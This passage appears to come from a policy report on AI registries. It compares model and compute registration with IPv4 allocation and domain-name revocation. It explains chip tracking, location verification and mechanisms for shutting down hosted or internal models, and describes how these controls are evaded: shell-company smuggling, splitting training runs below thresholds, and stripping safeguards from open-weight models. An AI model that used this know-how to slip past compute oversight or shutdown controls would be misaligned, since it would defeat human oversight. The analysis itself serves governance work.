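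With two updates per model per year, a registry at the higher line would handle between 90 and 296 updates annually, or two to six a week. A dozen skilled people could read these closely. If every version had its own entry, the work would grow quickly. McKernon and colleagues note that the GPT-3 family came to include at least fifty models. With fifty versions of each model, the range would become

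45 × 50 = 2,250 to 148 × 50 = 7,400 entries

This is tiny compared with the domain name system, but too many for a small office to study one by one. Grouping models into families therefore affects the workload more than the exact threshold does. New York lists developers, so its registry will probably have a few dozen entries at most.

A fixed threshold also becomes less useful as training methods improve. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation needed for a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. If this continued for three years, a level that once took 10²⁶ operations would take

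10²⁶ ÷ 2^(36/8) ≈ 4.4 × 10²⁴

That is below even the EU's threshold. Lowering the threshold would cover such models again, along with many others no longer near the frontier.

Kumar and Manning also consider a relative threshold that covers models within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. It would add only about 14 to 16 models a year through 2028, so the list would stay short and up to date. But developers would need to know the size of the largest run, which its owner may keep secret, and a model could qualify when training began but no longer qualify when it ended. A registry could set a fixed number each January based on the confidential figures it already held, so that developers would know the rule for the year.

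### Joining national registries

A developer with customers worldwide could soon have to register the same model in New York, Brussels and Beijing, with a different form and identification number in each. An international agency that monitors compute could bring these records together, or governments could connect the registries they already have.

The simplest method is for one government to accept filings made under another's rules. California, New York and Illinois all let developers meet certain state duties by following equivalent federal standards, as Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) explains. In New York, a developer can report incidents under an approved federal rule that is at least as strict, provided it gives DIGIT advance notice and copies of the reports. This option does not cover the disclosure statement, so the developer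 would still have to register with the state.

OpenAI's *A Blueprint for a Federal Framework* urges Congress to turn the common core of the three state laws into a national law. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by Tabassi and Duffy, reports that Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, has called for a standards body modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that oversees American stockbrokers under a federal agency's supervision. Brokers have to register with FINRA to do business with the public, so a close copy would probably include a registry. Either plan could replace several American filings with one, without reducing the number of filings abroad.

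McKernon and colleagues suggest mutual recognition, in which a registration in one country satisfies the requirements of another. This would work well for a developer's name, address and contacts, which mean the same everywhere. Financial regulators already identify companies across borders with the Legal Entity Identifier, a 20-character code that is unique worldwide. Accredited organisations in many countries have issued these codes since the 2008 financial crisis. An AI registry could identify each developer by its code and add a number for each model.

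Recognition is much harder for the rest of the entry. Llama 3.1, for example, is above the EU's threshold but below New York's, so New York would have no registration for the EU to recognise. China tests for banned political content, and no democratic government is likely to accept a pass as evidence of safety. If recognition were automatic, developers could also register in the most lenient country, much as abusers of domain names pick lenient registrars. Governments could avoid this by sharing the basic record and the model's number while each kept its own tests and right to refuse.

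Narayan proposes a more modest plan, in which American states could share confidential safety reports securely through an existing platform for financial regulation, without waiting for new legislation. State financial regulators have long used shared systems such as the Nationwide Multistate Licensing System, where a mortgage lender can apply to several states in one place and each state makes its own decision. New York is well placed to start, because its AI office is part of its financial regulator and the RAISE Act already lets that office send incident reports and internal-risk summaries to other government bodies.

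California would find it harder to join because its reports go to an emergency agency. Every state that received a report would also need its own legal protection against disclosing it. New York's exemption applies only to its own public-records law, so a journalist might be able to obtain the same report from another state. That possibility would give developers a reason to write less in their next report.

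## Address allocation as a model for registering compute

AI chips, like IPv4 addresses, are scarce and countable. A building full of chips is also harder for a developer to hide than a detail left out of a safety report. The regional internet registries (RIRs) have kept records of addresses since the 1990s, and continued to do so after the supply of unallocated addresses ran out.

### From free addresses to a market

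Regional internet registries (RIRs) used to give out addresses according to need. An operator paid fees to its registry but no price per address, and it had to show how it would use the addresses. Guidelines from 1996 set a common test that a network should use 25% of a new block immediately and 50% within a year. Requiring operators to show need discouraged hoarding but could not increase the total supply of addresses.

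IANA's pool of IPv4 addresses ran out in early 2011. The regional pools ran out at APNIC in April 2011, RIPE NCC in September 2012, LACNIC in June 2014 and ARIN in September 2015, according to IP.Network's *The Hidden Economy of IPv4 Addresses*. Huston's *IP Addresses Through 2025* (2026) notes that IANA still has 768 addresses left over, but they don't divide evenly among the five regional registries. APNIC kept a reserve and rationed it in small blocks. In June 2026, it had about 3 million addresses available and AFRINIC had about 650,000, while the other three had none, according to the NRO's *Internet Number Resource Status Report* (2026).

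The RIRs also began to let holders sell addresses to one another. They hoped a market would bring idle addresses back into use, and wanted the public record to show who had bought them. Prices were just below $10 per address before 2016, rose to between $45 and $60 by the end of 2021, and had fallen to an average of about $22 by January 2026. The latest figures come from the broker IPv4.Global, in CircleID's *October 2026 IPv4 Market Report* (2026). Addresses cost about $24.20 each in small blocks and about $14 in the largest, so a block of 256 costs roughly $6,200 and a block of 65,536 roughly $920,000.

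About 33 million addresses changed hands in 2025. Huston doubts that the market has done much to bring idle addresses into use, since the biggest recent drops in the number of idle addresses came when the US Defense Department and Amazon started using blocks they already held.

### Why buyers still need the record

A buyer has to know that the seller holds the block and hasn't already sold it to someone else. BTW Media's *IPv4 deals for ISPs* explains that a contract is not enough, because the RIR must accept the transfer and update its record. Many networks also check the record before they carry traffic for a block, though Curran (2021), the head of ARIN, pointed out that a registry does not issue a "right to route". The record is useful to lenders too, because companies can offer address blocks as collateral, according to SIDN's *IPv4 address block prices continue to fall*.

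The record is less reliable about who uses the addresses and where. A holder can lease out a block without a registry transfer. By Huston's count, the RIRs' transfer logs list only about 7% of the blocks that moved from one network to another during 2025. Some of the other 93% may have been hidden sales, but networks also move blocks for many other reasons.

The country listed in an entry is often just where the holder has its head office. Seychelles has 7.5 million registered addresses, or 68.5 per resident. The use of African addresses on other continents has caused a long dispute.

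### Property or permission

Nobody has settled whether a holder owns an address block or only has permission to use it. This matters most when a registry wants a block back, because it can withdraw permission from a holder that breaks its rules but would need a stronger legal reason to take away property.

Nortel, a Canadian telecoms company, filed for bankruptcy in 2009 and later agreed to sell 666,624 addresses to Microsoft for $7.5 million, or about $11.25 each. These were "legacy" addresses, issued before ARIN existed. Bloomberg Law's *In re Nortel's Recognition of Property Rights in IPv4 Numbers* argues that no contract restricted what holders could do with them. ARIN objected that addresses were not property and that Nortel could not sell them free of registry policies. According to BTW Media's *Regional RIR policies and their impact on IP allocation*, Judge Kevin Gross rejected this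 view in April 2011.

The outcome was more of a compromise than that suggests. According to IPv4.Global's *Are IP Addresses Property?*, the contract described what Nortel was selling as an "exclusive right to use" and to transfer the blocks. Microsoft also signed an agreement with ARIN, which accepted that Microsoft had the same practical rights as Nortel, according to a study by Mueller quoted in Heilman (2014).

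The registries still describe these rights differently. According to BTW Media's *The promise of uniqueness and the claim of ownership*, RIPE NCC denies that registration creates ownership, ARIN grants rights within its own database, and AFRINIC grants an exclusive right of use while denying that addresses are ordinary property. *Determining Ownership and Control of IPv4 Addresses* points out that a few American bankruptcy cases have raised the question of ownership without really testing it. The market works anyway, because buyers mainly want an entry that the RIR will transfer to them.

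### How chips differ from addresses

| | IPv4 block | AI chip |
|---|---|---|
| Supply | Fixed at about 4.3 billion addresses | Grows every year, while older chips quickly lose value |
| Source | Five registries | A few designers, most of which use one manufacturer |
| Legal status | Disputed | Ordinary private property |
| Use without an entry | Other networks may refuse the route | Works normally |
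| Proof a buyer needs | An entry the registry will transfer | An invoice and the chip itself |

A register of chips would be easier to start than a register of models. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, made over 90% of the world's advanced chips as of 2023, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. Fewer than one in 400,000 chips is a state-of-the-art AI chip, according to Belfield (2024) in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, so a register could ignore the chips in phones and cars.

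But owners would have little reason to keep their entries up to date, because a chip with no entry still works. Lenders might give them a reason. CoreWeave, a cloud company, borrowed $7.5 billion in 2024 against its chips and customer contracts, and a lender in such a deal would like proof that nobody else has a claim on the chips. Buyers of used chips might also want to know that they weren't stolen or smuggled. Lenders and buyers would support a record of ownership, but they have no obvious need for a record of what the chips compute.

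Chipmakers sell to whoever will pay, so the chip market has no equivalent of allocation by need. The closest attempt was a US export rule of January 2025 that would have limited most countries to roughly 50,000 advanced chips each through 2027. It would have rationed chips by a country's relations with the United States rather than by the buyer's planned use. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025.

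### Four ways to keep track of compute

Belfield proposes giving each state-of-the-art chip a unique ID and recording its ownership in a registry from manufacture to destruction. Manufacturers, sellers and resellers would report every transfer. The registry could begin with reports from just six companies (Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta). If a chip disappeared, its last recorded owner would be responsible, so each company would have a reason to check its buyers.

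Inspectors would audit a random sample. If 5% of the chips in a large data centre were missing, a check of 60 random entries would find at least one missing chip with a probability of

1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95%

A register of chip owners doesn't show who rents the chips. Only the cloud provider knows that, which is why Egan and Heim want providers to verify their customers. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed compulsory checks on foreign customers, but the Biden administration left office without issuing a final rule.

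In Belfield's plan, companies would tell the government about large data centres, planned frontier training runs and large cloud jobs for foreign customers. Auditors could test these reports by sending cryptographic puzzles to random chips. A chip that failed to solve its puzzle in time might be busy with an unreported training run. The auditors would learn whether the chip was in use without seeing what it was computing.

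**Location.** Satellite positioning is a poor way to find a chip, because the signals are easy to fake and often can't get through a data centre's walls, as AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains. The leading alternative measures delay. A "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a signal, and the chip replies with proof of its identity. If the round trip takes time t and signals travel at speed v, the distance d between them satisfies

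d ≤ v × t ÷ 2

Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so a chip that replies to a server within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,000 km away. If the server is in Kuala Lumpur, the chip can't be in Shenzhen, which is about 2,500 km away. A slow reply is much weaker evidence of where the chip is, since a busy network can also cause delay.

The landmark servers would probably cost a few million dollars a year. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* cites an estimate from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy of 100 to 500 servers at $25,000 each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million. The institute's earlier paper, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, put the cost of a basic software system at under $1 million for several years and suggested combining it with a central chip registry.

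CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (September 2026) gives a good reason to combine location signals with records of where chips should be. A signal can reveal that a chip is in the wrong place only if somebody has recorded the right place. CSET therefore wants one body to know every chip's intended location, even after several resales. It also recommends that a certified third party run the servers, to avoid conflicts of interest.

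### American law in late 2026

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022 but has no general register of where the chips are. In 2025 officials were hiding tracking devices in some server shipments, according to SiliconANGLE's *US government placing trackers in AI server shipments* (2025). In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people with illegally diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers and AI technology to China. In June the Commerce Department closed a possible loophole for exports through third countries, according to Sputnik (2026), a Russian state outlet citing NBC.

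The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in May 2025, would require a way to verify that exported chips have not gone to forbidden destinations. Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) quotes the version that a House committee passed in March 2026, which gives the Commerce Department a year to impose the requirement instead of the original bill's 180 days. The department could choose among signals, on-site audits and other methods. Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that the audits would be "periodic" instead of random, so a smuggler could prepare for them. The bill also lets companies simply attest to a chip's location, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), and attestation would be the weakest option.

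Congress may pass the bill as part of its annual defence bill. The House approved its version of the defence bill by 216 votes to 212 in July (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). The Senate's version had passed only in committee by mid-October (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). Negotiators were still discussing the chip provisions in mid-November, and a final text was expected in December.

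The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other chip companies, calls the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could do the tracking. Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. CSET judges that the system is feasible at a "non-trivial" cost and would produce useful leads, but that its weaknesses have had too little attention.

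Nvidia also worries that foreign customers will distrust chips that report on them. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* says the bill does not require a kill switch or any other mechanism that limits how a chip works. This answers much of the objection, but it also means the system could locate a smuggled chip without disabling it.

Foster plans a stricter bill for 2027 that would require a licence to operate advanced chips and a check before a chip could connect. This would be much closer to a DNS lookup, because a chip without a valid entry would be far less useful. Foreign customers would also have much more reason to worry.

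### An international agency

National registers would lose track of chips at the border unless governments shared their records. Belfield's paper, written in 2024 and posted online in July 2025, proposes an International AI Agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). It would set safety standards, monitor frontier AI projects and help more countries benefit from the technology. The plan has five steps:

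1. National AI safety institutes test frontier models.
2. The institutes form a network to share methods and results.
3. Governments agree on common safeguards at international summits.
4. The agency compares companies' conduct with their commitments and tries out remote monitoring of compute.
5. Inspectors visit the largest data centres and check random chips for tampering.

A separate Secure Chips Agreement would give countries a reason to cooperate. Members would export large quantities of advanced chips only to countries that met the agency's standards, much as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty restricts exports of nuclear material. A country that broke the rules would keep its existing chips but would fall behind within a few years. RIRs had similar leverage over growing networks while they still had addresses to give out. Most have lost it, but the agreement's members would keep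 theirs because chipmakers release a new generation every year or two.

Only a few governments would have to agree at first, because the main suppliers are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. But this is a treaty system backed by export controls, and it lacks the main attraction of the internet registries, which is that they work by private contract. Belfield thinks China would probably stay outside, which would leave the agency without inspectors in one of the two leading AI countries. Progress could also be slow. The IAEA was founded in 1957 and took until the early 1970s to agree its model for inspections.

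### A cluster with three customers

Suppose an American company buys 40,000 Nvidia H100 chips for a data centre in Ohio. It later sells them to a Malaysian cloud company, which moves them to Johor. The new owner rents 2,000 to a university, 8,000 to a drug company and 30,000 to an AI developer, which trains a model on them for 100 days.

An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a large training run might achieve 40% of that. One hundred days is 8.64 × 10⁶ seconds, so the developer uses

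30,000 × 0.4 × 10¹⁵ × 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 1.04 × 10²⁶ operations

This is just above the threshold in New York and California.

| Event | Ownership register | Location checks | Customer checks | Cluster and training reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sale | Yes, if the seller reports it | No | No | Only if the new owner must report its cluster |
| Move to Johor | Only if someone updates the entry | Yes, at the next check | No | Only if Malaysia requires reports |
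| Three rentals | No | No | Yes | Perhaps the largest |
| Training run | No | No | The customer, but not necessarily the purpose | Yes |
| Running the finished model | No | No | The customer, but not necessarily the purpose | No |

An address registry would have the same gaps. It would record the sale of an address block, but it might not record where the new owner used the block, and it usually would not record a lease. The Chip Security Act would mainly cover changes in a chip's location, since it applies to chips abroad.

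Now suppose the AI developer belongs to a Chinese company that can't legally import these chips. The chips are in the right place with the right owner, so ownership records and location checks would show nothing wrong. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* makes a fair point that a chip's location means little without context. Only a customer check could reveal the Chinese parent company, and an American law requiring one might not apply to a Malaysian provider.

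The developer could also rent 10,000 chips under each of three company names. Each job would then use about 3.5 × 10²⁵ operations, well below the threshold. The provider would have to discover that the three customers were connected, which domain registrars have often failed to do.

### How much a compute register would miss

Chip smuggling is the most immediate problem. Belfield described it in 2024 as relatively small and insignificant, which now looks too optimistic. CSET calls the diversion of chips to China "indisputable", though it can't quantify it. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, traces active routes through universities and Southeast Asian ports, and describes the ownership of one company that has imported $4.6 billion of chips. Smugglers often use a shell company that imports the chips legally, relabels them, ships them to China and then disappears.

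An ownership register would list a shell company as the holder, and making the last holder responsible does little good if that holder no longer exists. Location checks would help more, because a missing or slow reply would give investigators a lead, but the export control agency has few staff to follow up. A register would probably work better against careless resellers than against professional smugglers.

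Distributed training, which splits a run between distant data centres, could keep each site below a reporting limit. It was well short of the frontier in 2024, when the startup Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1 on machines on three continents. The model has 10 billion parameters and was trained on a trillion tokens, which took about 6 × 10²² operations, or roughly 1/1,700 of the 10²⁶ threshold. Developers have had two years to improve on this, and a register shouldn't depend on the gap lasting. Records of individual chips would be harder to evade than reports of large sites, because splitting up a cluster doesn't reduce its number of chips. Providers could also use customer checks to add up what one company rents from several of them, if they shared their data.

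If the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling at the rate Epoch AI estimated, the developer in Johor could match its model three years later with about 1,300 chips instead of 30,000. Belfield concedes that large algorithmic gains or advances in distributed training would make his plan much less attractive. His case depends on frontier training runs continuing to grow, possibly to 2 × 10²⁹ operations by 2030, which would take tens of millions of H100-equivalent chips and about 5 gigawatts of power. A project of that size could hardly stay off a register, but people copying three-year-old capabilities could do so much more easily.

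IPv4 addresses became less scarce in a similar way. Network address translation now lets over 30 billion devices share about 3 billion public addresses. The registry survived because networks still needed unique public addresses, even though the number of addresses no longer showed how many devices were online. Chip counts could likewise remain accurate but become a poorer guide to what the chips' owners can do.

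Finally, training reports leave out the compute that developers spend on running models. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token. For Llama 3.1 that is 8.1 × 10¹¹, so a service would reach 10²⁶ operations after

10²⁶ ÷ (8.1 × 10¹¹) ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁴ tokens

That is about 120 trillion tokens, none of which would count towards the training threshold. The omission matters more as models improve their answers by reasoning for longer and as companies run thousands of agents at once. A chip register would at least show who had the capacity to do this, and cloud providers could report customers with unusually high total use. This would need a separate limit, because a popular homework app could use as much compute as an automated hacking campaign.

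## Revocation and what it stops

If a customer check revealed the Chinese parent of the developer in Johor, an official would know whom to stop but would still need a way to do it. The internet's registries have several methods of revocation, from disabling one domain name to retiring a country's domain ending, and most are slower when they affect more people.

| Step | Who decides | Notice, appeal and time | What stops | Protection for bystanders |
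|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspending one name | Its registrar or registry | Often no notice; the holder can complain or sue; takes minutes | Website, email and anything else that uses the name | Quick reversal |
| Transferring a name to a trademark owner | One or three panellists | 20 days to reply, then court; about two months | The holder's control of the name | The name works until the ruling takes effect |
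| Ending a registrar's accreditation | ICANN | 21 days to fix a breach and 15 days' notice, then arbitration or court | Its business in generic names | Another registrar takes over the names |
| Replacing a generic registry | ICANN | Normally 30 days to fix a breach, then a ruling; much faster in an emergency | The operator's control of the ending | An emergency operator keeps the names working |
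| Retiring a country ending | IANA, once the country's code leaves an international standard | Five to ten years | Every name under the ending | Time to move |
| Deregistering an address block | The regional registry | Usually months of warnings, then arbitration or court | The entry and its signed routing records | Little apart from the notice |

### One name at a time

On 16 April 2025, GoDaddy Registry, which runs .us, suspended zoom.us by mistake. *zoom.us Outage* (Bezsonoff, 2025) attributes the mistake to a communication error between the registry and Zoom's registrar, MarkMonitor. Zoom (2025) found that its own name servers were answering normally, but for 107 minutes nobody could start, join or schedule a meeting, because each step needed a DNS lookup. People already in a meeting noticed no disruption. The registry and registrar have since put a lock on the name that blocks commands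 to suspend it.

Zoom had three companies working on the problem at once. A small charity would probably have to write to its registrar's support desk and wait. Afnic notes that the registrar may also have suspended the name itself, sometimes over a commercial dispute with the customer.

Trademark owners have a separate procedure, the Uniform Domain Name Dispute Resolution Policy, which every registrant of a generic name accepts when buying it. WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency, handles the most cases. The owner has to show that the name is identical or confusingly similar to the trademark, that the registrant has no legitimate interest in it, and that the registrant registered it and is using it in bad faith. A case about one to five names before a single panellist costs the owner $1,500. The registrant has 20 days to reply and can get four more on request. If the owner wins, the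 registrant has ten business days to go to court before the registrar cancels the name or transfers it to the owner.

WIPO took on 6,282 domain name disputes in 2025. Panels rejected 5% of the complaints and the parties settled 15%, according to Domain Name Wire's *WIPO handles record number of domain disputes in 2025* (2026). The registrant lost the name in nearly all the others.

*The Cost of Silence*, by Adjibi, Kleiman and colleagues, examined 42,306 domain-name disputes from the past decade and found that the registrant never replied in 39,116 of them. Silent registrants won 2.7% of the time, compared with 26.4% for those who defended themselves and 53.1% for those with lawyers. This gap alone doesn't show that silence loses cases, since a cybersquatter with no defence has no reason to reply. But the researchers also used language models to group disputes in which the panels had cited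 similar facts. They found 1,359 cases, about 3.5% of those undefended, that silent registrants lost although registrants who replied had consistently won on comparable facts. A frontier developer would always answer a notice from an AI registry, but someone who runs a few agents from home might not see it in time. A registry of agents would therefore need somebody to examine the evidence even when no reply came.

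### Ending a registrar's accreditation

ICANN can terminate a registrar's contract 36 days after the first breach notice. A registrar that goes to arbitration can ask for a stay, and the arbitrators have 14 days to order one. They must order it if the registrar shows that continuing to operate would not harm consumers or the public, or if they appoint an outside manager to run the registrar in the meantime. ICANN can act on three days' notice against a registrar that endangers the internet's stability.

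In practice, revocation takes longer. Trustname.com, an Estonian registrar that advertised itself as "bulletproof", got its first breach notice on 10 June 2026 for failing to act promptly on abuse, as ICANN's *Notice of Breach of Registrar Accreditation Agreement* (2026) records. Three more followed, and it lost its accreditation on 11 September, after 93 days. ICANN had been dealing with the registrar privately since at least February, according to Domain Incite. CircleID's *ICANN Terminates Two Registrars as DNS Abuse and Compliance Failures Escalate* says the median share of Trustname's names reported for phishing rose from about 0.7% to about 10% during the year. Trustname had promised improvements in February, June and July, and each promise gave its criminal customers more time.

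After terminating a registrar, ICANN moves its names to another one. This can be a large job. EstDomains, which ICANN terminated in November 2008 after briefly suspending the termination, managed about 281,000 names, according to eWeek's *ICANN Puts EstDomains Registrar Back on Chopping Block*. The transfer also depends on customer records that registrars must deposit. When ICANN terminated 0101 Internet of Hong Kong in January 2026, it alleged that the company had not been depositing these records, which made it harder to move its roughly 1,200 names. The registrars most likely to lose their accreditation are also the most likely to have neglected these deposits.

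### Freenom

Freenom, a Dutch company, gave away domain names under the country endings of Tokelau (.tk) and several African countries. ICANN had also accredited it as a registrar for generic names. Meta sued it in early 2023 for ignoring complaints about abuse, and that March Freenom stopped accepting new registrations. ICANN sent it three breach notices that autumn and ended its accreditation on 25 November.

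*ICANN cans Freenom* (Murphy, 2023) reports that many Freenom customers had been unable to rescue expired names or move them elsewhere. ICANN then rescued the names fairly well. Domain Name Wire reported that ICANN arranged with the registries not to delete names that customers couldn't renew during the changeover. Hill (2023), writing for ICANN, invited other registrars to take over about 13,555 names. ICANN's *Bulk Transfers* lists them as going to the French registrar Gandi, at no cost to the holders.

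None of this covered the country-code domains, where Freenom was the registry and had no such contract with ICANN. In February 2024, 12.6 million names under .tk, .cf and .gq stopped working without any procedure, about 930 for every name that ICANN's procedure had saved. A few days later, Freenom announced that it was leaving the business. Netcraft's *Cloudflare loses 22% of its domains in Freenom .tk shutdown* (2024) describes customers who learned of the shutdown only when their sites vanished. Olivier (2024) forwarded the news to an ICANN mailing list under the same title, remarked "Not ICANN's realm" and asked whether end users knew that.

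The shutdown reduced crime on those endings, where Netcraft was blocking 86.9% fewer malicious addresses than in December 2023. Much of the wider benefit had come earlier and with less disruption to existing customers. Netcraft's *Impact of Freenom halting registrations on cybercrime* found a dramatic fall in cybercrime after Freenom stopped taking new names and two countries left it. It is less clear how much crime fell overall. Dave Piscitello, a phishing researcher, told Krebs on Security (2023) that he saw no sign that phishing would level off, because phishers could choose from more than 2,000 other registrars.

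Freenom survived losing its accreditation, which shut it out of generic names only. *Freenom is back, but no longer free* (Murphy, 2026) found it selling .tk, .cf and .gq names from €8.22 a year in July 2026. Tokelau asked the operator of New Zealand's .nz for help in regaining .tk in 2023, according to *Freenom is “essentially finished as a company”* (Murphy, 2023), but Freenom still appears to run .tk.

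### Replacing the operator of an ending

ICANN has a better arrangement for generic endings. It keeps Emergency Back-end Registry Operators on contract to take over an ending if its registry fails. ICANN's *FAQ About Emergency Back-end Registry Operators (EBERO)* names three, which also run the Canadian, Chinese and British country endings. A takeover can be triggered by too much downtime in any of five functions: resolving names, accepting changes from registrars, answering queries about who holds a name, depositing backup data, and keeping the ending's records properly signed. The limit is four hours a week for resolving names and 24 hours a week for ownership queries.

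The first takeover was .wed in 2017. Domain Incite wrote that it looked more like a business failure than a technical one. Several people told the site that somebody had deliberately switched off the ownership queries, because this would trigger a takeover with far less disruption than letting the names fail. The second was .desi in October 2023, after its owner asked to give it up. It had nearly 1,900 names, according to ICANN's *DESI to Be Placed in the Emergency Back-End Registry Operator Program* (2023). The third, .nowruz in July 2024, had barely a dozen.

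The emergency operator mostly freezes the registry. After the .desi takeover, existing names kept working past their expiry dates but nobody could create new ones, as OpenSRS told resellers in *DESI transitioned to Nominet EBERO*. This protects customers well for a few months, and it is cheap because registries all use the same protocols and a list of names is a small file. Nobody has yet tried it on a registry with millions of names.

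Closing an ending for good takes longer. The Japanese company behind .goo asked on 29 September 2025 to end its contract. Domain Incite counted only one active name in .goo, yet the ending stayed in the root zone until 6 February 2026. A country's ending becomes due for retirement when its two-letter code is dropped from the ISO standard for country codes, as happened to Yugoslavia's .yu. Under a 2022 policy, the manager of such an ending has five years to close it and can ask for up to five more. Misconduct is not a ground for retirement, and in 2022 ICANN refused a request to remove Russia's endings.

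### Addresses and signed routes

A regional internet registry can deregister a block whose holder stops paying, breaks the contract or lied to get it. In May 2019 ARIN won an arbitration against Micfo, a company in South Carolina that had used shell companies to obtain more than 700,000 addresses. (Removing a regional registry itself is a much less settled matter.)

Deregistration alone doesn't stop traffic, because routers don't read the registry's directory. Signed routing statements, part of a system called RPKI, bring the registry closer to the routers, because holders sign them with certificates that the registry issues. Other networks then sort each announcement they receive into one of three classes:

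- valid, if it matches a signed statement
- invalid, if it conflicts with one
- not found, if no statement covers the block

If the registry revokes the certificate, the holder's signed statements no longer count. The holder's route announcements then usually change from "valid" to "not found". Nearly all networks still carry "not found" routes, because many legitimate routes have no signed statement. In April 2020 RIPE NCC accidentally deleted about 2,700 statements and restored them the next day, with little visible effect on traffic.

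A signed statement that contradicts a network's real announcements does far more damage. In January 2024 an intruder got into Orange España's account at RIPE NCC and published false statements about its blocks. The company's real announcements became "invalid", other networks dropped them, and about half its traffic disappeared for several hours. A registry could cut off a block in the same way, by signing a statement that no network may announce it or by giving the block to a new holder who signs their own. Either method would work only on networks that drop invalid routes.

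### When browsers stop trusting a certificate authority

A registry is binding only if relying parties check the record and act on it, and all these cases fit that rule. Suspending zoom.us took effect immediately because every new connection began with a lookup. Revoking a routing certificate does little because most networks treat a missing statement as acceptable.

Web certificates show both outcomes. A certificate authority can revoke one website's certificate, but for years most browsers accepted it anyway if they couldn't reach the server that listed revocations. Browser makers can also stop trusting the authority itself by removing it from a list in their software. Google, Apple, Microsoft and Mozilla maintain the lists used for almost all browsing, and Google's Chrome alone accounts for about two-thirds of it. Their decision to remove an authority takes effect on billions of devices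 with the next update, and few people click past the warning that then appears on affected sites.

In 2011 an intruder at DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, issued more than 500 false certificates. Someone used one of them to spy on about 300,000 people in Iran. The main browsers stopped trusting DigiNotar within days of the discovery, and it was bankrupt before the end of September. The Dutch government also relied on DigiNotar's certificates, so at its request Microsoft delayed the update blocking them in the Netherlands for a week.

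Later removals have been more gradual. Google and Mozilla phased out Symantec's certificates during 2018, while a competitor, DigiCert, took over Symantec's certificate business and reissued the certificates. When Google lost confidence in Entrust in 2024, Chrome rejected only certificates issued after a date in November and accepted older ones until they expired.

A few cloud companies have reach comparable to that of the browser makers, but they would find it harder to cut off a frontier model. Google lost very little by dropping Entrust, and a website could get an equivalent certificate elsewhere within minutes, often for free. A cloud company could lose its largest customer, and that customer's users would have to adapt to a model that behaves differently.

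### Hosted, internal and open-weight models

**Hosted models.** The operator can stop serving a hosted model within minutes by rejecting its customers' API keys, and a cloud host can stop it by shutting down the servers. If several clouds offer a dangerous model, a registry would need all of them to comply to stop it. In June 2025, Anthropic cut most of its direct supply of Claude models to Windsurf, a coding company, with less than five days' notice, according to Windsurf's chief executive. Windsurf kept some access by buying capacity from other companies that hosted the same models.

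An AI registry would rarely be able to shut down a model directly, but short-lived credentials could give it nearly the same power. If a model's registration expired every few days unless the registry renewed it, and hosts' software would not start a model without a current registration, the registry could stop a model by not renewing its registration. A failure at the registry could then stop every model at once, so hosts would need a grace period.

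**Internal use.** Only the company can switch off a model that runs on its own machines, and outsiders would struggle to confirm that it had. A regulator could order OpenAI to stop using the research model behind July's attack on Hugging Face. To check that OpenAI had complied, the regulator would need OpenAI's logs, an inspector on site or an employee willing to talk. Belfield's puzzles for randomly chosen chips couldn't show which model was running. A company that rents out chips has more power to stop a model running on them, though it may have to cut off all of a customer's work to do so.

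Removing an open-weight model from a registry, or from the site that distributes it, stops some new downloads but doesn't affect existing copies. After studying American companies that use Chinese open-weight models, the chairs of the House Homeland Security and China Select Committees (2026) pointed out that a company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into products that don't disclose where it came from.

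Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on American servers, and one assistant handles roughly 80,000 conversations a day with guests and hosts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Airbnb had never paid a Chinese developer or had a contract with one. If Alibaba lost every registration it holds, or withdrew Qwen itself, the assistant would keep running, because only Airbnb or its server provider could stop it.

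According to Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, the warning was that removal would take several years and billions of dollars in public money. In the chairs' foreword, however, those figures describe earlier Chinese technology, chiefly telecoms equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which Congress set aside $5 billion to replace. The foreword's estimate for AI models is months of work. The two estimates are compatible, since one company that knows which models it runs might switch in a few months, while a whole economy could need years because nobody has a list of the copies.

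The recommendations Smalley describes would make that list easier to build. They include an "AI bill of materials", which would state the models inside a product, and a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. Like a lookup, these measures work through relying parties, and the government is a very large relying party. They could lead companies that want federal contracts to stop using Chinese models.

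Revocation would do nothing to stop criminals. The chairs cite public reports that the attacker behind this autumn's breaches at several large South Korean banks used a hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model. They also note that a few thousand dollars' worth of compute can strip the safeguards from a powerful open-weight model. At most, a registry could help investigators identify which model such an attacker had used. The decision that matters is therefore whether to publish the weights, because no one can refuse access afterwards.

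Defenders of open weights can fairly answer that this permanence is an advantage. The House chairs themselves fear that Beijing will restrict foreign access to China's best models once companies depend on them. Such a restriction would immediately hurt customers of a hosted service, while companies with their own copies would miss only the later versions.

### Hospitals, firms and agents that depend on a model

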